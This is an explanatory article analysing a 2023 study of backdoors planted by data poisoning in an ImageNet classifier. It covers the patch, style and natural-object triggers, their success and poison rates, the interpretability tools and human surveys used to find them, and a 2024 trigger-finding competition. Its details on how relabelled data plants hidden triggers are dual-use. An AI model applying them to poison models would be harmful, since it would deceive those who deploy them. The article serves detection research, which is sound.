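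Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. A company that suspects a supplier of sabotage would be wrong to accuse it because of the junco patch. But someone who runs a traffic camera and wants to know whether a small sticker can change the classifier's output should take a similar alarm seriously, whatever caused the weakness. A benchmark that scores models only as "poisoned" or "clean" penalises a detector for reporting such a weakness in a clean model, even though the finding is useful.

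When the trigger is a natural feature, a tool can correctly detect a fault without showing whether an attacker caused it. For example, a tool might find that the network often classifies images containing forks as "cicada", which is a real fault. The relabelled training photographs would show where the fault came from, but either an attacker or a labelling bug could have produced them.

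## How often each kind of trigger works, and why the rates differ

In the 2023 network, every patch and style trigger worked on at least 82% of the test images, while no natural-object trigger worked on more than 43%. Casper and colleagues published the rates for twelve of the backdoors in the original study and added those for the four secret ones in 2024, after the competition to find them had ended.

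| Trigger | Kind | Works on | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
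| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |
| Spoon (secret) | Natural feature | Any image | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
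| Carrot (secret) | Natural feature | Any image | Drum | 32.2% |
| Chair (secret) | Natural feature | Any image | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Potted plant (secret) | Natural feature | Any image | Punching bag | 40.0% |

Even 17.6% is far above chance. An ordinary classifier should rarely label a photograph of a chair as a salmon, and one that picked among the 1,000 classes at random would do so 0.1% of the time. All sixteen backdoors are present, but the natural-object triggers work much less reliably than the others.

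### Comparing universal triggers

Because all the natural objects were universal, the right-hand column gives the fairer comparison:

| Kind | Average of all triggers | Average of universal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Style | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Natural feature, published | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| Natural feature, secret | 28.5% | 28.5% |

The gap between natural objects and the rest is too large to attribute to chance. If the kind of trigger made no difference, the four universal patches and styles would have only a 1 in 495 chance of taking the top four of the twelve places.

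The smaller differences mean much less. Styles move ahead of patches in the right-hand column because that column leaves out wood grain, the one style that worked relatively poorly. All four class-conditional rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the researchers tested each trigger on the 50 validation images of its source class. If so, wood grain worked on 41 of the 50 ladle photographs and jellybeans on 48 of the 50 piggy bank photographs. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for wood grain's success rate runs from about 69% to 90%.

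The secret objects did worse on average than the published ones, but this could also be chance. Of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight natural objects as the published ones, 14 give a gap at least this wide in either direction.

### Which photographs count as tests

The definition of the attack success rate doesn't specify where the triggered test images come from. Testers can add a patch or a style to any photograph, but they have to find photographs that already contain a natural feature such as a fork.

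Casper and colleagues describe their rates as the effectiveness of the backdoors "when inserted into validation-set data". That description fits a smiley, but the researchers didn't insert the forks, and they don't explain in the main text how they chose the fork photographs. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), illustrates natural features with unaltered images in which the researchers had detected the object, so they probably ran the same detector over the validation set.

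The poisoning code might settle the question, but the researchers initially kept it out of their public repository. Stephen Casper, the study's lead author, explained why in an interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on the risks of AI. Knowing which detector they had used would have helped competitors guess the secret objects. (It would have been a good hint. All eight natural objects are among the 80 categories of COCO, a dataset often used to train detectors.)

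The researchers may have used a lower threshold for testing than for training, which would have reduced the measured rates. The training threshold let through about one image in 1,500, which would give about 33 photographs of each object in a validation set of 50,000. But assuming the usual rounding, the 32.2% rate for carrots requires at least 59 photographs, and the 42.8% rate for donuts requires at least 138. With a lower threshold, the test photographs would include more donuts that are half out of the frame, and more bagels mistaken for donuts, than the training photographs did.

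The scenes also differ. The rates for universal patches and styles presumably average over all kinds of photographs, while photographs with forks mostly show food. It would be fairer to paste the smiley onto the same photographs of forks and count how many the network labels "bullfrog".

An average over found photographs may also understate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker with a copy of the network can try a dozen pictures of forks and use one that works.

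### Poison rates

Too little poisoned data is a weak explanation for the gap, because the natural objects worked less often despite having more poisoned images. About one training image in 1,500 was poisoned for each natural object, against one in 3,000 for patches and for styles. Casper and colleagues don't specify whether the lower rate applies to each patch and style or to all the triggers of that kind together. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, so a fork had about 850 poisoned images. A patch had about 430, half as many, if the rate applies to each trigger, or about 110, an eighth as many, if the four patches shared the total.

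The poisoned images for each class-conditional trigger made up a large share of the class it applied to. With one in 3,000 training images poisoned for each trigger, about 430 poisoned wallets would make up roughly a third of the wallet class, since a typical ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. This may be why the green star worked as well as the smiley, even though the network had to recognise both the star and the wallet.

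Higher poison rates don't reliably go with higher success rates across studies, either. The table is based on the assumption that one in 3,000 applies to each patch or style.

| Study | Trigger | Poison rate | Altered pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Added to faces | Under 0.01% | About 50 | Over 90% |
| Casper and colleagues | Patches and styles | 0.03% | About 430 each | 82–100% |
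| Casper and colleagues | Published natural objects | 0.07% | About 850 each | 31–43% |
| Turner and colleagues | Corner pattern with correct labels | 0.15% | 75 | Over 50% for half of the classes |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | Several, in vision transformers | 1% | 500 on CIFAR-10 | 40–70% for some models |
| Wenger and colleagues | Objects found in Open Images | 20% | About 625 | 68% |

Karayalçin and colleagues used models with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and explain that attacks with lower rates generally fail. Yet the 2023 patches and styles succeeded at rates of about 0.03%. One reason is that the number of poisoned pictures also depends on the size of the dataset. 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 pictures, only about 1.2 times as many as each 2023 patch had.

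The rates also differ because some triggers are harder to learn. Many of the attacks on the vision transformers use changes that people can hardly see, whereas a 2023 patch covers 8% of the image. Karayalçin and colleagues also fine-tuned two other types of transformer with a poison rate of 10%. To get a high enough success rate, they trained for five epochs with the simple patch from *BadNets* and 20 with the slight warp from *WaNet*. They left out an attack that hides its trigger in the low frequencies of the image (its smooth, gradual changes) because its success rate never reached 5% in the transformers available to them.

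The type of network and the attacker's knowledge of it can matter just as much. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared several poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, not all of them backdoors. One attack succeeded 45% of the time on a ResNet-18 but 8% on a VGG11. Another succeeded 85.0% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5% when the attacker did not. A clean-label backdoor attack succeeded 5.0% and 6.5% of the time in the same two conditions. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

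### Forks that kept their labels

The poison rate also ignores pictures that contain the trigger but have the correct label. Let *R* be the number of training pictures with the trigger that the attacker relabelled, and *U* the number that kept their labels. The share with the wrong label is

*ρ* = *R* / (*R* + *U*)

For the smiley, *ρ* is practically 1, because the researchers pasted in nearly all the smileys of that kind in the training set and always labelled those images "bullfrog". For forks it must be lower, because the detector missed some forks or scored them below the threshold.

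To see the effect, imagine a network that can tell only whether a picture contains a fork. If it gives "cicada" a probability of *p* for every such picture, its average loss on them is

*L*(*p*) = −*ρ* ln *p* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this function is −*ρ*/*p* + (1 − *ρ*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *ρ*, so training moves *p* towards *ρ*. When the trigger is a smiley, the network can become almost certain of the new label. But if 1,500 training pictures contain forks and 850 of them have the new label, *p* settles at about 0.57, however long the training lasts.

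A real network also uses the rest of the picture, so the same reasoning applies within each class. Suppose that 40 photographs of carbonara contain forks. The best guess for a new photograph of carbonara with a fork is "cicada" if the attacker relabelled 25 of them, but still "carbonara" if the attacker relabelled only 15. With an average success rate of 37%, the fork could therefore work nearly always on some classes and hardly ever on others. Casper and colleagues published only one rate per object, so we can't tell from their figures whether this happened.

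The chair, which has the lowest success rate of the sixteen triggers, is the best illustration. ImageNet's separate classes for barber chairs, folding chairs and rocking chairs together have about 3,900 training pictures. If the researchers relabelled 850 pictures for the chair, as they did for the published objects, *ρ* was at most about 0.22, and counting the chairs in other classes would lower it further.

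The other objects fit this pattern less well. Apples, spoons and potted plants also overlap with ImageNet classes ("Granny Smith", "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot"), while forks, carrots, donuts and sandwiches have only more loosely related classes, such as "bagel" and "cheeseburger". The four objects with a close match in ImageNet worked 30% of the time on average and the other four 36%, a small difference. Potted plants did better than all but one of the other natural objects.

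A network might also avoid the conflict by learning how the relabelled pictures differ from the rest. The detector is most confident about large, clearly visible forks, so the pictures containing these were the ones relabelled "cicada". The network could learn that only a clearly visible fork means "cicada", and this rule would fail on many of the test photographs if the researchers chose them with a lower confidence threshold.

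This explanation for the gap seems the most convincing because it follows from how the researchers made the training data and applies to every natural object but to none of the universal patches. They could test it by counting the fork images that kept their labels, but their main text doesn't give that count.

### Detector errors and varied objects

In the AXRP interview, Casper attributed the low rates to the detector, which was far from perfect, and to the many types, shapes, orientations and positions of natural objects. He did not mention any experiment that tested either explanation.

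A detector can miss forks, which lowers *ρ*, or find forks that aren't there. False detections in the training data mean that some of the relabelled pictures don't contain the trigger. But even if half of the 850 relabelled pictures had no fork, the other 425 would be about as many poisoned pictures as each patch had.

The measured success rate falls when the detector reports objects that aren't in the test photographs. If a share *q* of the photographs really contain the trigger object, and the backdoor works on a share *s* of those, the measured rate is about *q* × *s*. If natural objects really worked 95% of the time, like patches, *q* would have to be 0.39 to bring the measured average down to 37%, so the detector would have to be wrong about 61% of the test photographs. For chairs it would have to be wrong about more than 80%. An imperfect detector may be wrong about 20%, in which case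 the true success rate for the published objects would be about 47%. Detector errors could therefore explain some of the gap between natural objects and patches, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

Varied appearance is harder to assess. Slight variation can't be enough to make a trigger unreliable, because the patches changed in colour and position from picture to picture and still worked at least 92% of the time. Styles varied too. Casper said in the interview that style transfer is hard to do consistently, sometimes wiping out much of what is recognisable in the picture and sometimes barely changing it. But the front and back views of a chair differ more than two distorted smileys do.

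Karayalçin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a trigger takes more processing when it varies between pictures, because the network needs several layers to turn the different versions into one signal. They measured a trigger's average effect on a transformer's internal activity, added it to the activity for clean pictures, and checked how often this produced the target class. The method worked even in the earliest layers for triggers with a fixed pattern, such as a small square in the corner, but in the early layers it fell short of the backdoor's normal success rate for triggers that differ with each picture, such as a warp. They did not test natural objects, though, and a trigger that takes more layers to recognise can still work almost every time once the network has learned it.

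The face experiments also fit this explanation, since the volunteers all wore the same few objects and most of these worked well as triggers. But every training picture with a trigger had the attacker's label, so *ρ* was practically 1, and we can't separate the effect of a consistent object from that of consistent labels.

### Small objects and competing classes

Every 2023 patch covered the same area and was fully visible apart from its blurred edges, but a fork may be only a few pixels wide and a chair may be mostly hidden under a table. Forks, spoons and chairs, which are thin or often partly hidden, worked 24% of the time on average, compared with 38% for the other five natural objects. This is weak evidence that size and visibility matter, because it's easy to find such a pattern among eight rates after seeing them. The face experiments are better evidence, and in those the earrings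 did badly because of their position rather than their size.

A trigger must also raise the target class's score above the true class's, because a classifier returns the class with the highest score. This requirement alone can't explain why success rates differ between kinds of trigger, because it applies to patches too. A patch leaves about 92% of the photograph visible, so the true class can still score highly.

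Natural objects have another disadvantage as triggers, which is that they may raise the true class's score, as a fork does for a plate of food. Suppose "carbonara" would lead "cicada" by 6 points without the fork, and the backdoor adds 7 points to "cicada". A smiley trigger, which has no previous link to pasta, would make "cicada" win by 1 point, but a fork that also adds 2 points to "carbonara" would leave "carbonara" ahead by 1. Researchers could measure these effects by editing forks out of test photographs and comparing the scores before and after.

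Style transfer can help the attack in a second way besides adding the trigger: it can wipe out recognisable parts of a picture, which weakens the evidence for the true class. This could be why the two universal styles had the highest average success rate, though two styles are too few to be sure.

### Several triggers in one photograph

Natural-feature triggers can also interfere with one another when they appear in the same picture. A photograph of a table laid for dinner might contain a fork, a spoon and a chair, which are triggers for "cicada", "lawn mower" and "coho salmon". The network can return only one label, so if the photograph counts as a test of all three triggers, at least two of the tests must fail. The training data has the same problem, since each picture can have only one label.

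This doesn't affect patches and styles, assuming the researchers applied one at a time. It may partly explain why forks, spoons and chairs have three of the four lowest rates, since these objects often appear together. Wenger and colleagues removed overlapping classes to avoid a similar problem. Researchers could investigate this further by removing every test photograph with more than one trigger and recalculating the rates, without retraining the 2023 network.

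To separate the other explanations, researchers would have to plant the fork backdoor in several networks. They could start with a training set from which they had removed every picture with a fork, then add 850 poisoned pictures in one of four ways:

- Paste the same fork into all of them. This is an ordinary patch and should work about 95% of the time.
- Paste in many different forks. If the success rate is lower than with a single fork, varied appearance is a cause.
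- Use real photographs of forks that people have checked by hand. If these do worse than the pasted forks, the cause is probably that real forks are small, partly hidden or surrounded by food.
- Use the photographs that the detector picks, and put the remaining photographs of forks back with their correct labels. Any further drop is due to the detector and the forks that kept their labels.

### An earlier set of rates

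Casper and colleagues report no repeated runs. The closest substitute is an earlier version of their study, which used the same twelve triggers, target classes and stated poison rates. In that version, they reported that every patch and style trigger worked on at least 85% of images, and that all but one of the natural-object triggers worked on at least 50%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

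In the final version, none of the natural objects reached 43%, wood grain fell to 82%, and the loss of clean accuracy was 2.9 points. At least three of the four published objects therefore lost more than seven percentage points between the two versions. The main text of the final paper doesn't mention the change.

The rates may differ between the two versions because the researchers trained a new network and added the four secret backdoors to the twelve mentioned in the earlier paper. Four more backdoors could have reduced clean accuracy further, and spoons, chairs, carrots and potted plants would have competed as triggers with forks and sandwiches in the same photographs. Or the researchers may have changed how they chose the test photographs. The three kinds of trigger rank in the same order in both versions, but the exact rates for natural objects depend on details that neither version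 reports.

The rates could also differ in another architecture. Casper and colleagues backdoored a second network, a VGG-19, to test saliency methods, but their table of success rates covers only the ResNet-50. Karayalçin and colleagues backdoored vision transformers but didn't test styles or natural objects as triggers. If vision transformers rely less on texture than a ResNet-50 does, styles could lose some of their advantage. The fork images that kept their labels would cause the same conflict in any architecture.

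## Whether people can find each kind of trigger

Someone given a backdoored network normally has no photograph with the trigger in it and no reason to think of smileys or wood grain. Casper and colleagues tested whether feature synthesis could help in an easier version of this situation, in which they gave each tool the target class, such as "bullfrog". The tool generated pictures that pushed the 2023 network towards that class, and people then tried to pick out the trigger from the pictures.

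The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each trigger, they made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten with the best loss.

### How the methods make pictures

Feature visualisation adjusts a whole image until it strongly activates one neuron. If *s_t* is the network's score for the target class, the method looks for the image *x* that maximises

E[ *s_t*( *τ*(*x*) ) ]

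Here *τ* is a small random change, such as a shift or rotation. Averaging over many changes keeps the result from depending on exact pixel positions. The best image for "bullfrog" might show frogs, a smiley or both, because the network has learned to respond to each.

Casper and colleagues tried four versions. Two, the Fourier versions, build the image from waves of different frequencies and adjust the strength of each wave. The other two use a small network called a CPPN, which takes a position and returns a colour, so the images tend to contain smooth shapes. In each pair, one version visualises the target class's output neuron and the other visualises ten neurons from the second-to-last layer. To choose those ten, the researchers doubled each neuron's activation in turn and measured how much the target class's score rose.

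An adversarial patch is a computed picture that causes a wrong answer when someone pastes it into a photograph. Using the mask formula for patches, the method looks for the *δ* that minimises

E[ *L*( *f*( (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *τ*(*δ*) ), *y_t* ) ] + *λ* · *TV*(*δ*)

The average covers many photographs *x* and many positions of the mask *m*. For a class-conditional trigger, all the photographs come from the source class. The total variation *TV* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row of grey pixels with values 50, 60 and 70 has a total variation of 20, while a row with values 0, 255 and 0 has one of 510. Penalising total variation discourages specks and noise. TABOR, a trigger inversion method, searches for the mask as well as the pattern. For the style triggers, the researchers let it change the whole image.

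When an algorithm can set every pixel freely, it often finds a pattern that fools the network but that a person wouldn't recognize as anything. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) describes this as a common failure of trigger inversion, because such patterns exist in clean models too. One remedy is to have the algorithm control an image generator instead of the pixels. Two methods in the 2023 study did this with a generator trained to produce realistic pictures. The older method perturbs the generator's internal activations to make one patch at a time, while the newer one retrains the generator to produce many different patches that fool the network.

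The last method, SNAFUE, replaces synthetic patches with real pictures. Casper and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with the generator.
2. Pass them and about 265,000 natural images through the backdoored network, and record the activations of the second-to-last layer.
3. Give more weight to the patches that fool the network best and to the neurons that respond consistently to all ten. A neuron with a mean activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets a weight of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.
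4. Take the 300 natural images whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers.
5. Paste these 300 into 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the probability of the target class most.

Step 4 removes pictures of frogs from a search for the bullfrog trigger. SNAFUE can find only images that are in its collection. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers themselves to the collection, SNAFUE returned the right one among its ten images in only two of the four cases.

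### What 1,000 people recognised

The researchers made ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that combined the pictures from all of them. They sent each survey to 100 people, and nobody took more than one. For every trigger, participants chose which of eight options the generated pictures resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning, to make the choice moderately difficult. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

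Averaging the published scores over the four triggers of each kind gives:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Fourier, target class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| CPPN, target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
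| Generator, perturbed | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The combination had the highest score over all twelve triggers, at 49%, but its lead over the perturbed generator is too small to show that it works better. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger had guessed at random, a score of 49% would mean that about 42% of people recognised it.

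The averages hide large differences between methods on the same trigger. The perturbed generator's pictures led 98% of people to the fork, and the retrained generator's led only 1% there. For the strawberry, it was the retrained generator that did better, with 69% against 10%. The best single method for each trigger, compared with the combination, was:

| Trigger | Best single method | Its score | All nine together |
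|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | CPPN, target class | 97% | 70% |
| Clownfish | Generator, perturbed | 93% | 73% |
| Green star | CPPN, target class | 73% | 55% |
| Strawberry | Generator, retrained | 69% | 35% |
| Jaguar | Fourier, target class | 35% | 12% |
| Elephant skin | Generator, retrained | 43% | 4% |
| Jellybeans | TABOR | 45% | 7% |
| Wood grain | Generator, perturbed | 26% | 7% |
| Fork | Generator, perturbed | 98% | 88% |
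| Apple | SNAFUE | 97% | 94% |
| Sandwich | Generator, retrained | 100% | 96% |
| Donut | Generator, retrained | 86% | 45% |

For every patch and every natural object, at least one method led more than two thirds of people to the right answer, but no method led even half of them to it for any style. A user can't tell which method is best without already knowing the trigger, so Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together. In their survey, however, the combination always scored lower than the best single method, presumably because the useful pictures appeared among many misleading ones.

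Stephen Casper had helped develop the three best single methods. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but researchers usually know how to get good results from their own tools, and the other methods might have improved with the same attention.

### Worse than guessing

People picked the right style 14% of the time on average over the nine single methods, about what guessing would give, but they weren't guessing at random. If 100 people guessed at random, their score would fall between 6% and 19% about 95% of the time. Of the 36 scores for styles, 14 were below this range and 12 above it. Nobody correctly picked elephant skin or wood grain from the CPPN pictures for the target class, so those pictures must have looked more like one of the wrong options.

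The high scores need as much caution as the low ones. TABOR had the best result for jellybeans, yet its pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that participants who had to choose picked the option that looked most like the noise, which happened to be correct. A photograph of jellybeans probably does look more like coloured noise than most photographs. The combined survey supports this suspicion, because its participants saw TABOR's pictures along with all the others and chose jellybeans only 7% of the time.

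The same effect could have raised some scores for patches and natural objects, such as TABOR's 47% for the strawberry, but it can't explain scores of 97% or 100%.

### Replacing people with CLIP

Surveys cost money, so the researchers also tried an automatic version of the test. CLIP is a model trained on pictures with captions. It turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and matching pictures and texts get similar embeddings. To answer a survey question, the researchers computed the cosine similarity *c_i* between the generated picture and each option *i*, and converted the eight similarities into probabilities:

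*p_i* = exp(*k* · *c_i*) / Σ_*j* exp(*k* · *c_j*)

The constant *k* turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. With *k* = 100, an option with a similarity of 0.30 gets a probability of about 95% if the other seven each have a similarity of 0.25.

CLIP gave the right answer an average probability of 13% over the nine methods, while people averaged 29%. Most of CLIP's success came from two triggers, the sandwich (54%) and the clownfish (39%). The other ten averaged 7%, well below chance. The sandwich result is doubtful, because CLIP gave "sandwich" a probability of 63% for TABOR's noise, from which only 12% of people chose it. CLIP may have given "sandwich" a higher probability than the other seven answers whatever the picture showed.

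CLIP also gave its three lowest averages to the three methods that had helped people most, the two generator methods and SNAFUE. A developer who used CLIP to choose between tools would have rejected the best ones. Casper and colleagues conclude that human trials remain the better standard for now.

### When the user already has a triggered photograph

Saliency methods need an image to explain, so they can't help a user who has never seen the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested them in an easier setting, with photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They ran 16 methods from a standard software library on two backdoored networks, the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 photographs from outside the target class.

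Each method gives every pixel a number between −1 and 1 for its influence on the output. The method's score is the Pearson correlation between these numbers and the true answer, the patch's mask. The correlation is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. In an image of four pixels with the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, a method that returns 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 scores about 0.56.

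For comparison, the researchers used an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network. Only one of the 16 methods, occlusion, consistently beat it. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

The edge detector is harder to beat than it seems, because a smiley or a star has strong outlines that may stand out from the photograph. The score also rests on the assumption that the network uses the whole patch. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, which take up a quarter of the patch, a saliency method that marked exactly those pixels would correctly show what the network uses but score only about 0.48. Occlusion may score higher in this case, because covering a large square also marks the area around the important pixels.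 Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

The test covered only patches, so it can't be used to compare the three kinds of trigger. A style trigger's mask would be 1 at every pixel, and correlation with a constant is undefined.

### The 2024 competition

After the study, Casper and colleagues invited other researchers to beat the 49%. From September 2023 to March 2024, entrants could submit ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve published triggers, and the organisers tested these on 100 people with the same kind of survey. MIT CSAIL, which ran the competition, lists four successful entries on its *Challenges and Prizes* page and credits the first with a new record.

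The winning entry, by a team led by Jieun Yun, improved the retrained generator. It added a penalty for patches that resemble the target class, so that a search for the bullfrog trigger would not return frogs. It also compared the backdoored network with a network without backdoors. A backdoor can make a network confuse the target class with classes that look like the trigger, and the team used such differences between the two networks to select patches.

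FEUD, by a team from Carnegie Mellon University, came second. It first computes an adversarial patch, again with a penalty for resembling the target class. A program based on CLIP then describes the patch in words. Finally, a diffusion model uses the patch and its description to generate a realistic image.

TextCAVs came third. It generates no pictures and instead measures how strongly a class responds to a word. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, train a linear function *h* that converts CLIP embeddings into activations of the network's second-to-last layer. For a word *c*, this gives a vector *v_c* = *h*(CLIP(*c*)). Only one linear layer lies between these activations and the class scores, so the sensitivity of class *k* to the word is

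*S_c,k* = *w_k* · *v_c*

where *w_k* contains the weights that lead to class *k*. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the vector for "fork" is (0.6, 0.8) and the weights for "cicada" are (1, 2). The sensitivity is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If an ordinary network gives only 1.0 for the same word and class, the difference of 1.2 is a sign that something has linked forks to cicadas. For the competition, a language model supplied a list of words related to the ImageNet classes, and the method ranked them by this difference.

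Nicolson and colleagues also used TextCAVs on chest X-rays, in a case much like a natural-feature trigger. They changed no labels or pixels, but removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung and no tube, pacemaker or similar device, so the network could use the devices to predict the diagnosis. Of the 50 sentences to which the collapsed-lung class was most sensitive, 44 mentioned such devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data.

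Prototype Generation, which placed fourth, optimises pixels directly with as few constraints as possible, so that its pictures show what the network has learned rather than what a generator tends to produce. It also rewards variety among the pictures. Its developers found that simply maximising the class score tended to hide a trigger among the ordinary features of the class. They changed the objective, but this did not eliminate the problem.

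### Guessing the secret triggers

The competition's second challenge was to name the four secret triggers by any method. Entrants had one guess for each. SNAFUE appeared again here, in an entry by another researcher:

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
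| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Some of the wrong guesses relate to the target class instead of the trigger. For the carrot trigger, whose target class was "drum", one wrong guess was a barrel, which is shaped like a drum. For the potted plant trigger, whose target class was "punching bag", one was boxing gloves.

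Both methods that identified all four triggers compared the backdoored network with an ordinary one. This comparison may have distinguished the planted triggers from everything else the classes respond to, which fits the argument that a defender needs information from outside the poisoned training set. An ordinary ImageNet network is easy to download, but someone who buys a classifier trained on private data may have nothing to compare it with.

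The guesses are better evidence than the survey in one respect, because entrants had no list of eight options. However, the entrants were specialists with months to work, and they knew the target classes and that all four triggers were natural objects. A real investigator would have to search all 1,000 classes and would probably find many odd associations that nobody planted. For example, searches with SNAFUE have shown that in ordinary networks, black-and-white birds can produce the label "killer whale" and red cars can produce "fiddler crab".

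### Why weak triggers can be easy to find

The most reliable triggers were not the easiest to find. Styles were about as reliable as patches but stayed hidden, while people recognised the much less reliable natural objects well. Four of the five entrants guessed the chair, the least reliable trigger. Across the twelve published triggers, the attack success rate and the combined survey's score have a correlation of about −0.7, but this mostly reflects differences between the three kinds and doesn't show that weak backdoors are generally easier to find.

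The attack success rate for forks is an average over clear and unclear photographs, whereas feature synthesis searches for the best possible case, such as a large, clear fork in the middle of a patch. If the network responds strongly only to clear forks, the success rate will be low, but the generated picture can still be unmistakably a fork.

Casper and colleagues caution that planted backdoors may be much easier to find than ordinary faults, because poisoning tends to create strong associations. People found the natural-object triggers despite their low success rates, which makes this concern somewhat less serious. The concern remains because the association with a trigger such as a fork can be weak on average but strong for the most effective fork.

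Natural objects also had an advantage unrelated to their appearance, because all of them were universal triggers, while only two of the four patches were. Averaged over the nine single methods, the two universal patches scored 43%, the two class-conditional patches 24% and the natural objects 40%. Natural objects were therefore no easier to find than universal patches.

### Local patches and picture answers

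Most of the successful methods generate a small patch, which seems a poor way to look for a style that covers the whole image. A patch could show a few jellybeans, but it can't change the surface of the piggy bank next to it. This may have made styles harder to find.

The survey gives some evidence against this explanation. TABOR could change the whole image when it searched for styles, and the four versions of feature visualisation always fill it. These five methods averaged 15% on styles, compared with 13% for the four that make patches. This comparison is limited because three of these five methods failed on every kind of trigger. Only the CPPN pictures for the target class are a fair test, and they scored 62% on patches, 45% on natural objects and 6% on styles. TextCAVs doesn't depend on where a feature is in the image either, and in their report on the competition, Casper and colleagues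 still describe style triggers as elusive.

None of these methods searches directly for a style. A method that did would adjust a target Gram matrix, apply the resulting style to many photographs and check how often the network returned the target class. If that method failed, it would be much stronger evidence that styles are inherently hard to find.

The form of the answers is another possible problem, because the eight options were pictures for patches and styles but words for natural objects. A word such as "donut" fits any round thing with a hole, whereas small differences may stop a participant from matching a distorted patch to one particular picture of a strawberry. But a picture also shows the exact colours, so it isn't obvious which format makes the task easier.

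Whichever way it goes, it can't explain the gap between patches and styles, because both had pictures as options. The captions from FEUD help with the rest, since the program described all twelve triggers in words without seeing any options. Moore and Shriver, two of its developers, published these captions with their code:

| Trigger | What the caption describes |
|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | A yellow object with a face |
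| Clownfish | A clownfish in water |
| Green star | A green star-shaped object |
| Strawberry | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out |
| Jaguar | A dog in the grass with a toy |
| Elephant skin | A plate of food with bananas |
| Jellybeans | A dog in a basket with a cake |
| Wood grain | Many birds on a tree branch |
| Fork | A fork on a plate |
| Apple | Someone holding a blue and green object |
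| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag |

If the fruit and the hamburger count as correct, the captions identify all four patches, three of the four natural objects and no styles. A generous marker might also accept the tree branch for wood grain. The survey shows the same pattern, so the choice between words and pictures probably didn't cause it. Two of the failures again point to the target class. The jaguar style leads to "vizsla", a dog, and elephant skin leads to "ice cream", which can be served with bananas.

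Casper and colleagues offer two explanations for why the styles stayed hidden. Current tools may be unable to show them, or survey participants may find styles too hard to recognise even when shown correctly. The network may also have learned only a style's colours. If so, a tool could correctly produce a brown smear for wood grain and still be counted as failing, especially when the wrong options have similar colours.

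Researchers could narrow this down with a simple survey that shows people ten photographs restyled with the jellybeans, instead of pictures from a tool, and offers the same eight options. If people chose correctly, the survey would be fair and the fault would lie with the tools or with what the network had learned. If they didn't, even a perfect tool would have failed this test.
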